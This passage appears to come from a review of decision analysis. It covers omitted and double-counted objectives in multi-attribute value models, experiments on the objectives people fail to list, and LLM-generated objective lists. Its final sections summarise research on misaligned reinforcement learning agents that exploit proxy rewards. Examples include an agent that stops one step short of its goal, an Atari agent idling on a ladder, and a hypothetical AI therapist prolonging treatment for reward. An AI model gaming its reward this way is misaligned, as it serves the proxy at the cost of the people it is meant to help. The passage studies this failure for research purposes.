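The best option's lead over the runner-up is usually smaller when there are more options. If full scores are normally distributed, the average lead is 1.13 standard deviations with two options, 0.54 with ten and 0.39 with fifty. A smaller lead lowers the hit rate, but switching between options with nearly equal scores loses little value. Doubling every difference between the options' scores doubles the value loss but doesn't change the hit rate, because the same option still ranks first in the reduced model. A study that reported only hit rates would therefore miss part of what Kusumastuti and John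 describe.

Abdeen, Methling and von Nitzsch (2024), in *Incomplete objectives in decision making*, also study omitted objectives, asking how they affect the identification of the most promising alternative, the natural question for someone who will carry out only one option.

Steep weights explain much of the variability. The table covers a model with five uncorrelated attributes and ten options whose scores are normally distributed. It shows the average effect of omitting each attribute in turn, first with steep weights and then with equal weights. Losses are in standard deviations of a single attribute.

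| Weight of the deleted attribute | Correlation with the full model | Average value loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.362 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.093 |
| 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.032 |
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.014 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| 0.20 (all five equal) | 0.89 | 0.073 |

With equal weights, it makes no difference which attribute is omitted. With steep weights, omitting the top attribute causes about a hundred times as much loss as omitting the bottom one, although its weight is only nine times as large. For minor attributes, the average loss is roughly proportional to the square of the weight, so halving a small weight cuts the loss to about a quarter. This is milder than graceful degradation, in which the loss is proportional to the weight. These are averages, however, and omitting a minor attribute can still change which option ranks first when the scores are close.

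An analyst who says that a model "probably lacks something" has said little about the likely damage. If the weights are steep, the model is probably fine unless the missing attribute is the most important one. In the example above, omitting that attribute removes about 43% of the full model's advantage over picking an option at random.

Real weights tend to be fairly even in large models. Marttunen and colleagues report that in 61 objectives hierarchies the highest weight was mostly between 0.1 and 0.25. Under the bound from the last section, deleting the most important attribute from such a model would lose at most a quarter of the scale, and deleting a typical one much less. An option that leads by more than 0.25 would stay ahead whichever single attribute was deleted.

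### A Swiss wastewater decision

The most detailed reanalysis, by Marttunen and colleagues, covers two completed environmental decisions. One concerned an area near Zürich where three wastewater treatment plants were running close to capacity. The original analysts had compared 13 options on 19 objectives for ten stakeholders. The options ranged from central systems to treatment units in people's cellars and gardens, and the objectives ranged from clean groundwater to the hours residents would spend on maintenance.

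The researchers wanted to know whether a shorter list of objectives would have been enough. They first drew a network of the objectives that served as means to others. Then they asked an expert their two screening questions, how important each objective was in general and how much the options differed on it, and multiplied the two ratings to get a "relevancy" class. This product is an informal version of the bound, and it can flag objectives that people consider important but on which the options barely differ. On contamination of groundwater from sewers, the options' scores ranged only from 0.75 to 0.78 on a scale of 0 to 1. On biocides in groundwater, all 13 options had the same score, so removing that objective could not have changed any ranking.

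Next they calculated the correlations among the 18 objectives on which the options differed. Of the 153 pairs, 59 had a positive correlation above 0.4 and 20 had a negative correlation of similar strength. Some objectives almost duplicated one another. Options that needed little private space also had few sewer failures, enough drainage capacity and few infections from direct contact with wastewater, and every pair of these four objectives had a correlation of at least 0.9.

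Energy use, costs, flexibility and citizens' say in decisions were negatively correlated with most other objectives. A principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of objectives that account for most of the variation among options, also separated these four from the rest.

The researchers also tested how sensitive the ranking of the five leading options was to each weight. Starting from equal weights, they set each objective's weight in turn to 0, which is the same as deleting it, and then to 0.25. The ranking did not change for 12 of the 18 objectives. Changing the weight of the residents' time had the largest effect, moving the best option down to fourth place.

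From the relevancy and sensitivity results they chose six objectives to delete:

| Deleted objective | Relevancy | Sensitivity | Span across the 13 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of management | Low | Low | 35% to 72% on a management scale |
| Groundwater contamination from sewers | Low | Low | 0.75 to 0.78 on a quality scale |
| Unnecessary road works | Low | Moderate | Many to hardly any |
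| Yearly rise in costs | Low | Moderate | 0.3 to 5.7 francs per person |
| Private space needed | Moderate | Low | 0 to 1.8 square metres per user |
| Electricity use | Moderate | Low | 5 to 310 kWh per person per year |

Removing all six objectives and rescaling the other weights changed the top option for only one of the ten stakeholders, whose first and second choices swapped places. Seven stakeholders kept the same top three in the same order, and for the other two, the third and fourth options swapped places. The hit rate was therefore nine in ten after almost a third of the objectives were removed.

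This is better than would be expected by chance. If the 18 objectives had been uncorrelated and equally weighted, deleting six at random would leave a correlation of 0.82 between the reduced and full models. The two models would then agree on the better of two options about 80% of the time, and on the best of 13 less often.

Marttunen and colleagues attribute this to the many positive correlations between objectives. That seems right for private space, since three near-duplicates of it remained in the model. Electricity use is harder to explain because it was negatively correlated with most of the other objectives. Perhaps costs and the other two objectives in its group carried the same information.

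The other reason for the good result is that the researchers chose six objectives that looked safe to delete. They had tested sensitivity on the same 13 options, which made some stability likely but didn't guarantee it. That test used equal weights, while the final comparison used the stakeholders' own, which differed widely. The yearly rise in costs had even been among the three objectives to which the ranking was most sensitive. The result shows that a careful analyst can find six objectives to drop, but not what would happen if a committee forgot six at random, or forgot costs, which had very high relevancy and strong negative correlations with several other objectives. The ten stakeholders' results also aren't independent, since they all judged the same options with the same scores.

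### Peat extraction in Finland

The other case involved 48 watersheds in western Finland. The planners wanted to identify those where new peat extraction would carry the highest and lowest risk of harm through poorer water quality. An early version of their model had 16 objectives, but they dropped flood risk and waterfowl hunting before the final version. Marttunen and colleagues put all 16 through the relevancy analysis, with a consultant answering the questions. The analysis rated only the two dropped objectives as low and rated 11 as very high.

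There was less duplication than in Switzerland. No correlation exceeded 0.8, although positive correlations were twice as common as negative ones. The model was again fairly insensitive to the deletions, but the analysis identified no further objectives to remove. Two objectives out of 16 is a much smaller reduction than six out of 19, which suggests that analysts have to work out how much they can safely cut for each decision.

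Deciding whether to drop an objective takes judgment as well as statistics. The researchers found it difficult to decide from the correlations and principal components alone, because a high correlation can have several causes. Two objectives may overlap, like the ecological quality of a lake and the quality of its water. One may lead to the other, as phosphorus leads to the overgrowth of algae. Or both may share a cause, as when neglected sewers leak into groundwater and also collapse.

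The cause of a correlation between objectives doesn't affect a choice among the existing options, because a closely correlated objective can still stand in for the omitted one. The cause matters when someone proposes a new option. The Swiss options that needed little private space also had reliable sewers, but the engineering doesn't require the two to go together. The analysts had generated the options by combining measures into strategies, which produced clusters that did well or badly on several objectives at once. An engineer who combined the measures differently could break the correlation, and sewer reliability would then no longer stand in for private space.

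### What the two designs share

A simulation can delete attributes at random from any number of decisions, but its designer chooses the correlations and the value curves, and Durbach's disagreement with Stewart shows how much one such choice can matter. A reanalysis uses the correlations and weights from a real decision, but it is limited to decisions that somebody has already modelled, and the researcher may delete only attributes that look expendable. Because the two methods have opposite weaknesses, their broad agreement is reassuring. In both, moderate omissions usually do moderate damage, except when the missing attribute is heavily weighted, or when it favours different alternatives from the other attributes and the leading alternatives are close in overall value.

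Both designs treat the fullest available model as the truth. This assumption holds by construction in a simulation, but in a reanalysis the full model includes only the objectives that a particular group of people listed. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found that people leave out nearly half of the objectives they later recognise as relevant to them. A reanalysis therefore measures the effect of shortening an already incomplete list. The Swiss result gives the effect of removing six of 19 objectives, but if the stakeholders had 25, the full model's recommendation may already have been wrong.

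The error can also be in the full model. Marttunen and colleagues point out that the quality of management may matter only because it affects other objectives in the list. If so, the 19-objective model counted it more than once, and deleting it may have improved the model. The one stakeholder whose top choice changed would then have received better advice from the shorter list, even though the change counts as an error in the reanalysis.

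In both designs, the list of options is fixed before the researcher deletes any attributes, either generated by the program or supplied by the original analysts, so the omission cannot change it. In practice, objectives also guide which options people look for and which they keep. Marttunen and colleagues mention a case in which the analysis left two options that were alike on many objectives. The decision makers then had to look closely at one part of the hierarchy that had been only a detail before, so an objective that seemed expendable at the start could have decided the choice.

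The Swiss engineers drew up their 13 options for a project that included electricity use among its objectives, and the options used between 5 and 310 kWh per person per year. Deleting electricity use from the finished model did little harm because the worst option used only 310 kWh. If electricity had never been an objective, the engineers could have saved money with a design that used 3,000 kWh, and the reduced model would have included the saving but not the consumption. The simulations and reanalyses cannot detect this kind of loss because their data do not include the option that would cause it.

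## Experiments on the objectives people fail to name

Researchers who delete electricity use from a finished model can measure the effect because they know what is missing, but people who write down their own objectives don't know what they have left out. Researchers can estimate what people omit by asking them to list their objectives and then showing them a longer list. In most of these experiments, people leave out about half of the objectives they later call relevant, and they rate the ones they missed almost as highly as the ones they named.

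### Listing, ticking and matching

Bond and colleagues ran three studies with business students, using the same procedure in each. Participants first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a particular decision. They then ticked the relevant entries on a master list of about 30 objectives that the researchers had compiled, and matched their own entries to the ones they had ticked. A ticked objective with no match counted as "recognised", meaning the participant accepted it as relevant but had not thought of it unaided. Finally, participants ranked or rated the objectives by importance.

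| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | MBA programme, already chosen | MBA programme, already chosen | Summer internship, still open |
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Named unaided | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only from the list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In Study 1, participants wrote down 7.4 objectives on average. The table shows 6.0 because some entries matched nothing on the master list and others matched several items. All the participants had recently chosen an MBA programme, so they should have known what mattered to them. Even so, 10% had not named their most important objective, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. They still tended to name the objectives that mattered most to them, since the ones they recognised on the master list but had not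 named made up an average of 1.4 of their top five and 2.6 of the next five.

Participants in Study 1 ranked the objectives just after seeing which ones they had named themselves, and may have ranked those higher to look competent. In Study 2, participants therefore circled their top ten objectives and received those ten by email a week later to rank. This time 35% had not named their most important objective, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. Recognised objectives made up 3.8 of the average top ten, so random ranking would have put a recognised one first about 38% of the time, barely more than the 35% observed. Named objectives did rank slightly higher on average, at 5.1 compared with 5.8 for recognised ones.

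In Study 3, students who were actually looking for an internship had more time, a week, to think about their objectives. They were reminded partway through and encouraged to consult others, but still missed more than half of their objectives. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had named 7.4 on average and those they had only recognised 6.8.

### Twelve executives

The same paper describes a case at Seagate, which had a strong reason to get its list of objectives right. In the mid-1990s the company, then the largest maker of disk drives, had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted common objectives for the merged business. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them on subjects they had barely mentioned, and sent each a written list to correct.

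The combined list had 39 specific objectives in eight categories. The average executive had named 14, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. Keeney asked directly about the company's objectives for its customers, yet only six of the 12 executives named a specific one. Only one named a specific objective for society.

The 36% is not quite comparable with the students' results because the executives endorsed the combined list as a group, and some might have rejected a few items if they had each ticked it individually. The executives also covered a larger share of the categories than of the specific objectives, naming at least one objective in 5.2 of the eight categories on average. How incomplete a list looks therefore depends on how finely the master list divides the objectives.

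### Is "half" too high?

Because ticking a box takes no effort, people may tick a sensible-looking objective just to seem thorough. Bond and colleagues reply that the participants were anonymous and were unlikely to give a high rating to an objective they had ticked only for show. In Study 3, the rating form included an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and one that only five people had ticked, improving communication skills. These scored 2.9 and 4.7, well below the 6.8 for recognised objectives, so participants were not rating everything highly. This is decent evidence that the recognised objectives mattered to people, but weaker evidence against over-ticking, because the mentoring objective was not on the master list and nobody could have ticked it.

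The number of objectives people tick may also depend on the length of the list. Participants in the three studies ticked between 46% and 51% of the objectives they were shown. If people keep ticking about half of a longer list, the share they "missed" will rise even if the lists they wrote themselves stay the same.

Laziness is a less likely explanation. If some participants had stopped writing early, those with the shortest lists should have recognised the most new objectives afterwards. In Study 1, the correlation between list length and the number of new objectives recognised was instead slightly positive (0.18) and not statistically significant.

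Overlap between the listed objectives is a bigger problem. The internship list has separate entries for enhancing one's résumé, becoming more attractive for full-time jobs, working at a respected company and getting a full-time offer from the firm. A student who wrote only "helps me get a good job" has arguably covered all four, but might match it to just one and appear to have missed three. The researchers deliberately did not separate fundamental objectives (wanted for their own sake) from means objectives (wanted for what they lead to), since the same objective can be either for different people. That is reasonable for a study of memory, but it makes the number of missed objectives a poor guide to how many separate attributes a value model would lack.

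The matching introduced errors in both directions. Some students matched generously; one paired a multicultural group of co-workers with the chance to meet senior managers. Bond and colleagues think such matches made people's lists look more complete than they were. But their analysis of Study 1 also dropped an average of 1.8 entries per person that had no counterpart on the master list. Counting those entries lowers the share missed from 56% to 49%. The estimate that people miss about half seems fair for items on a list of this kind, but it is probably too high for distinct concerns.

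### Why people miss objectives, and what helps

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) investigated why people fail to name objectives. They had students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them a master list and asked why they had missed so many. Students attributed the omissions to thinking too narrowly in 49% of the 78 usable answers and to thinking too shallowly in 36%.

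The data from 2008 fit both explanations. The researchers sorted each master list into four categories and counted how many objectives each person named in each. In the first study, people named 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. If the categories had made no difference, the figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36. The omissions therefore cluster by category, though people also missed some objectives in their best category. This clustering is a problem for a value model because a neglected category may have no similar objective left to substitute for a missing one.

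Three experiments tested ways to help people name more of their objectives. In the first, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then tried again under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating" and added an average of 4.5 more. Their lists then covered 12.5 of the 21.9 objectives they later ticked, up from 9.6, but still missed 43%.

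In the second experiment, on choosing an MBA programme, some participants had headings from the start and no second attempt. They wrote an average of 12.7 entries, against 9.2 for people without help, but both groups missed an average of 7.9 objectives on the master list. The extra entries were more specific but didn't cover any more of the list. A third group saw four sample objectives first and missed 10.8. Seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall, an effect well known in memory research. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or rankings, so they were unlikely to have helped people think of other kinds of objectives.

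In the third experiment, 295 students listed their objectives for an internship, 6.39 on average, and then each received one of six prompts. Five prompts began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Prompt | Objectives added | Participants who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20.0% |
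| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, then add any, under four headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

Asking people to check their list did almost nothing. Telling them it was probably incomplete increased additions fivefold, and a high target increased them further. The added objectives were about as important as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28). But the table counts entries, and the second experiment showed that people can write more entries and leave just as many gaps, so coverage probably grew less than the number of entries did.

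Bond and colleagues advise people to list their objectives on their own, then try to double the number, and only then look at a master list.

### Long lists in public decisions

These results seem to conflict with the tendency to include too many objectives in public decisions. Marttunen and colleagues reply that the 2008 participants were making hypothetical personal choices without help, whereas a public decision usually has a facilitator and many stakeholders. But "hypothetical" doesn't fairly describe Study 3, whose students were choosing internships at the time. Facilitation doesn't explain much either, since Keeney's executives had an expert prompting them.

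The number of objectives named depends more on how many people take part. Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019), in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, surveyed 71 stakeholders in five Swiss wastewater decisions. Without help, people named 3.3 objectives on average, fewer than the business students did. Those who saw a master list averaged 12. Category headings and an exercise in taking another person's perspective made no substantial difference. Yet the participants in each decision together named 30 to 38 distinct objectives, and five to nine people were enough to produce that many.

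A simple calculation gives a similar number. If each person independently names 36% of the full list, as the Seagate executives did on average, five people will together name about 90% of it and nine will name about 98%. Real groups do worse than this on objectives that few members think of. Without one particular executive, Seagate's list would have had no specific objective for society. An objective that nobody thinks of never reaches the combined list, so neither study could count it as missing, and a committee with far too many objectives may still lack an important one.

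### Lists written by language models

In *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), Simon and Siebert tested how well a language model can list the objectives for a decision. They took six decisions for which decision analysts had published carefully developed objectives, and asked GPT-4o mini to list objectives for the same decisions. They scored the results from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and at least one author of each original paper reviewed the scores.

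The lists were easy to understand, with a median of 6.25, but scored only 2.75 for completeness, 3 for avoiding redundancy and 2 for conciseness. Most had 20 objectives. The 20 for evacuating large buildings omitted risks to rescuers, disruption to the building's operations and the effect on friends and relatives. The lists for automated driving left out speed and comfort but included response time, which matters mainly as a means to safety. One decision, on energy use in the US Department of Defense, scored 5.5 to 6 for completeness. Its published objectives came from public documents, which the model may well have seen in training.

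A longer prompt that explained all nine properties and told the model to leave out means objectives made little difference. It raised 15 of 54 scores, mostly by half a point, and lowered six. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert then added techniques for thinking up objectives, such as imagining an ideal option, together with an expert critique of the model's first attempt.

| | Cybersecurity: long prompt | Cybersecurity: with both additions | Drug development: long prompt | Drug development: with both additions |
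|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Nonredundant | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Concise | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |

Redundancy improved a great deal, but completeness hardly improved at all. This makes sense because a critic can see that two objectives in a list overlap, but has to know independently what belongs there to notice that one is missing. Simon and Siebert also avoided critiques that would give away the answer, which limited how much the model could add.

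GPT-4o mini is a small model, but the larger ones tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave broadly similar results, though Gemini's lists were shorter. All of them are well behind the models of late 2026, so the scores may understate what current models can do. Some newer tools build a check for overlap into the process. In *CritLens* (2026), a system for choosing products from reviews, a language model drafts four to six main criteria with two to four subcriteria under each, explains step by step why they don't overlap, and passes them to a person for review.

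The model's 2.75 out of 7 doesn't show that it did worse than a person who names half of their objectives, because the model was scored against a list built by experts and the students only against the objectives they had ticked themselves. Keeney judged the two lists for building evacuation "better than most individuals could create", though unfit for a formal analysis because they included means objectives. A model's list is probably most useful as an easily produced master list. Simon and Siebert recommend that people brainstorm before they look at it, and the 2010 experiment, in which showing people four sample objectives did harm, supports this advice.

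### How much a typical list leaves out

Study 3 allows a rough estimate of how much weight the omitted objectives carry. If each objective's weight were proportional to its importance rating, the 7.9 objectives that people recognised but had not named would carry about 52% of the total weight, or 6.5% each. Their share falls to 47% if the zero point for importance is set at 4.7, the rating of the objective that few people had ticked. A single omitted objective therefore typically carries fairly little weight, but people omit about eight at once, and when the options are fixed, the possible loss of value is limited only by the combined weight of those objectives.

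This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since several of the eight may repeat something the person did name. It also uses importance ratings as weights, although these ratings don't reflect how much the options differ. Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions.

The average also obscures the most worrying case, in which one objective far outweighs the rest and missing it accounts for most of the potential loss. Between 10% and 35% of the MBA students had missed the objective they ranked first.

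## Redundant objectives, double counting and means treated as ends

A list of objectives can also count one concern twice, under two names. An additive model then gives that concern two weights. Since the weights must sum to 1, every other attribute gets less weight, which amounts to partly omitting it.

Suppose the planners choosing among the three clinic designs list both "low cost" and "affordability", don't notice that these are the same thing, and give each the weight they meant for cost. After rescaling, the weights are as follows.

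| | Cost | Access | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended weight | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Weight with cost counted twice | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The other three attributes have each lost 26% of their weight. Option A now scores 0.707 and option B 0.696, so the planners choose A, although B is better on the intended weights. Their choice is worth 0.055 less than B, the same loss as when they left out safety, because both mistakes lead to A.

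The bound on omissions carries over with one sign reversed. A model that counts attribute k twice ranks the options by V(a) + wₖvₖ(a), and the same steps as before give

V(a*) − V(a′) ≤ wₖ(vₖ(a′) − vₖ(a*)).

A beats B by 0.2 on cost, so the loss could be at most 0.07. Adding more copies distorts the weights further. A concern listed under m names gets a share of mwₖ/(1 + (m−1)wₖ) of the total weight, so listing cost under five names would give it 73% and leave safety with 6%.

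None of this happens if people divide the original weight between the two names. If planners split cost into construction and running costs and share the 0.35 between them, cost still has a total weight of 0.35. But people don't usually divide a weight so neatly.

### The splitting bias

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight value trees, diagrams that break broad objectives into narrower ones. Each tree had three objectives, specified by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree with more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that infer weights from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues think spelling a concern out makes it come to mind more easily.

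Marttunen and colleagues list five experiments on this splitting bias, including one by Borcherding and von Winterfeldt from the same year. All five found that splitting an objective changed its weight. Telling participants to avoid the bias did not always prevent it.

If a flat buyer divides "character" into the appeal of the neighbourhood and the look of the building, character as a whole tends to gain weight. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, attribute this effect to a general habit of spreading quantities fairly evenly over whatever categories are presented. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, modelled this habit by assuming that people start from equal weights and adjust too little towards what they really want. Weights from employees of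 an electric utility supported the model.

For example, someone who moves only halfway from equal weights to their real ones would give cost a weight of 0.30 when it is one of the clinic's four attributes. If the list split cost into three parts, making six attributes, those parts would together get 0.425. Despite this large increase, B would still beat A, by 0.698 to 0.653. A splitting bias of this size does less damage here than outright duplication.

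It is less clear how many individuals have the bias. In a value tree from Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), one branch held four of the six attributes. Participants gave this branch an average weight of about 0.5 when they judged it as a whole and 0.64 when they judged its parts. Yet one participant included in those averages gave it 0.77 and 0.79, which is almost perfectly consistent. The 0.64 is also close to four sixths (0.67), as expected from the drift of group averages towards even weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998), argue against using such averages to draw conclusions about individuals.

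In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) found that dividing an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it. They put this down partly to people using numbers that express little more than a ranking. For example, a person might give four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 points when asked to start with 10 for the least important, but 100, 90, 80 and 70 when asked to start with 100 for the most important.

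Suppose this person has three attributes and splits the top one into two parts, which then rank second and last out of four. With the steep numbers, the split attribute's total weight falls from 0.57 (40 points out of 70) to 0.36 (50 out of 140). With the flat numbers, it rises from 0.37 (100 out of 270) to 0.47 (160 out of 340). The person's ranking is the same in both cases, so the direction of the bias depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. An analyst therefore can't correct for splitting just by taking weight away from the more detailed branches.

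### Sixty-one real decisions

Most of the experiments used students making hypothetical choices. Marttunen and colleagues looked for similar effects in 61 published environmental and energy cases, which gave them 230 sets of weights. They couldn't test the splitting bias itself, because that requires two versions of the same list. Most of the cases also used hierarchical weighting, in which people weight the main branches and the objectives within each branch separately, and the analyst multiplies the two weights.

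Objectives in larger branches tended to get less weight, which Marttunen and colleagues call the asymmetry bias. In 71% of the 103 sets they could compare, the average objective in the smallest branch had more weight than the average objective in the largest. In 20 sets, the most important objective was in a branch that didn't have the highest weight, and in 17 of those it was in the smallest branch. If one branch has two objectives and another has five, and all seven matter equally, the larger branch should get 2.5 times the weight of the smaller. If people give the two branches equal weight, each objective in the larger one gets 0.10 instead of 0.14.

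The pattern doesn't prove a mistake, since nobody knows the stakeholders' true weights and some small branches may contain the more important concerns. But it suggests that the damage from a duplicate depends on which branch it is in. If "affordability" is next to cost in the economic branch, the branch's weight may hardly change, and the duplicate takes weight from the other economic objectives. If it is in the social branch, cost can receive weight from both branches.

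The study found no sign that individuals give all objectives equal weights. The lowest weight among the main objectives averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the weight sets were close to equal. This rules out a strong version of the equal-weights habit but doesn't refute Jacobi and Hobbs, because people can start from equal weights, adjust too little and still end up far from equality. The cases were also a hand-picked sample, many of them from Switzerland and Finland. Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, wrote that there is limited evidence on how cognitive biases appear in such procedures.

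### Emissions and illness

A concern can also get too much weight when it appears only once, if the attribute is a proxy for something else. In the pollution experiment by Fischer and colleagues, participants traded the cost of pollution control against the illness that pollution causes, and separately against the level of emissions. From the first set of judgments and the link between emissions and illness, the researchers calculated how much weight emissions should get in the second. Nearly all participants gave emissions more weight than that, and the excess was large enough to cause a substantial loss in a simulated policy decision.

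Suppose someone cares equally about the full ranges of cost and illness, but going from the highest emissions to the lowest would remove only 40% of the illness range. Emissions should then get 0.4 times the weight of cost, or 0.29 of the total. A person who feels that health and money matter equally will give emissions a weight of 0.5. Fischer and colleagues compared whether people reason from a best guess about the illness, from the worst case, or from a general sense of how important each objective is. The data strongly favoured the last explanation. The same insensitivity to range spoils direct ratings of importance, and it is harder to avoid with a stand-in such as emissions because the person has to judge a causal link as well as a preference.

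### Why decision analysts leave means out

Putting emissions and illness in the same model would count illness twice. For example, a model might give cost and illness equal weight and compare two plans that cost the same. Plan X fits filters to a bus depot and scores 0.6 on illness. Plan Y moves the depot away from a school and scores 0.8, so its overall score is 0.1 higher. If the analyst adds emissions with the same weight, and X scores 0.8 on emissions while Y scores 0.1, X wins easily, even though fewer children fall ill under Y.

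Keeney (2007), in *Developing Objectives and Attributes*, holds that fundamental objectives should define why the decision maker is interested in the decision. Cutting emissions is not a fundamental objective if people would stop caring about emissions once they harmed nobody. Emissions still belong in the forecast of how much illness each plan will cause. Experts can correct a forecast when the evidence changes, but if the link between emissions and illness is hidden in a weight, it looks like a matter of taste and nobody checks it. Listing means as objectives also narrows the search for options, since a team trying to cut emissions is unlikely to think of moving the depot.

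An objective can be both a means and an end. For example, someone may value a river for its own sake and for the drinking water it supplies. The model can then include both the river and drinking water as objectives, but the weight on the river should reflect only its value apart from drinking water.

### A small reward for getting close

For a single choice among fixed options, then, counting a means as an end causes a limited loss. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that the loss can be much larger for a system that acts repeatedly. They study reinforcement learning, in which an AI system, called the agent, learns whichever behaviour collects the most reward. They imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she did so for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but it will cook more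 vegetables if it concludes that she likes their taste.

Their formal example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0 per step. If it tries to move, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay, or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common state. The designers want the highest average reward per step, so the agent should always move.

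Suppose the agent is trained on a proxy reward that equals the true reward everywhere except in the instrumental state, where the proxy is M/20. The table shows the calculation for M = 100 and ε = 0.01.

| Behaviour | True average reward | Proxy average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Reach the instrumental state and stay | −1 | 5 |

A full round trip takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting in the common state. The agent can therefore collect the reward of 100 only about once in a hundred steps, but the 5 at every step. The best behaviour under the proxy is to stop one step short of the goal and stay there for ever. This gives the lowest possible true average, worse than never leaving the common state. With this proxy, the same thing happens whenever ε is below 1/19, however large M is.

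In value-model terms, the average reward is a weighted sum in which the attributes are the shares of time spent in each state and the weights are the rewards. Time at the terminal goal can range only from 0 to about 1%, while time in the instrumental state can range from 0 to 100%. The full swing on the goal therefore adds 0.98 to the average reward, while the full swing on the instrumental state adds 5 under the proxy. The instrumental reward is small compared with M, but it has the larger weight once the ranges are taken into account.

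### What the theorem assumes

In the general result, conflation means mixing reward with value. The value of a state, V*, is the total future reward expected from it under the best behaviour, relative to the long-run average. A proxy conflates the two to degree β if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals (1−β)r + βV*, where r is the true reward. The instrumental state has a low reward, but its value is high because the goal is one step away.

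By Theorem 1, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, every behaviour that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof shows that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are sufficient. For β = 0.1, that means ε below 1/30 and M above 900.

These conditions are stricter than necessary. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the switch comes at a β of about 0.02. Below that, the agent behaves exactly as intended, but just above it, the average reward drops from 0.97 to −1. In any one version of this example where the goal is worth pursuing, a small enough conflation is harmless. The theorem's "slight" means that for each degree of conflation, there is some version in which it is ruinous.

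Marklund and colleagues argue that a real proxy can mix reward and value like this when developers learn a reward from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. People judge a stretch partly by where it leaves the agent, but the standard method assumes that they add up only the rewards along the way. If the comparisons are between single steps from the same state and link all the states, and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β = 1. This result also assumes that people judge the future by V*, as if they expected the best possible behaviour from then on. In the three-state example with β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the agent stops short of the goal as long as M is slightly above 1. Longer stretches give a mixture of reward and value instead.

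Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. They suggest two warning signs for other environments: the agent can't often revisit states with high reward, and it can often visit states with high value but rewards well below average. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both. The player must climb a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose learned reward favours getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist might get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise for years.

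Rewarding progress doesn't have to cause this problem. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to do it without changing which behaviour is best. The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same amount when it leaves for a less promising one, so staying put gains it nothing extra. This works when designers write the extra reward themselves. It helps less when a reward learned from human choices already contains a bonus for progress of unknown size.

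### Comparing omission and redundancy

Redundancy in a written list is much easier to find than omission, as the critiques of the language models' lists showed. An analyst can compare the objectives in pairs, or ask why each one matters and see whether the answer is another objective on the list. Neither check reliably reveals a missing objective, and the experiments by Bond and colleagues suggest that most lists lack several. A learned reward has no list to inspect, so developers may notice a misplaced bonus only when the agent misbehaves, for example by getting stuck at the top of a ladder.

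With fixed options, both errors have similar limits. They differ when someone adds an extreme option, such as clinic design D, which is perfect on cost, access and quality but has a safety score of −10.

| | Full model | Cost counted twice | Safety omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.640 | 0.707 | 0.735 |
| Option B | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.676 |
| Option C | 0.605 | 0.552 | 0.553 |
| Option D | −0.650 | −0.222 | 1.000 |

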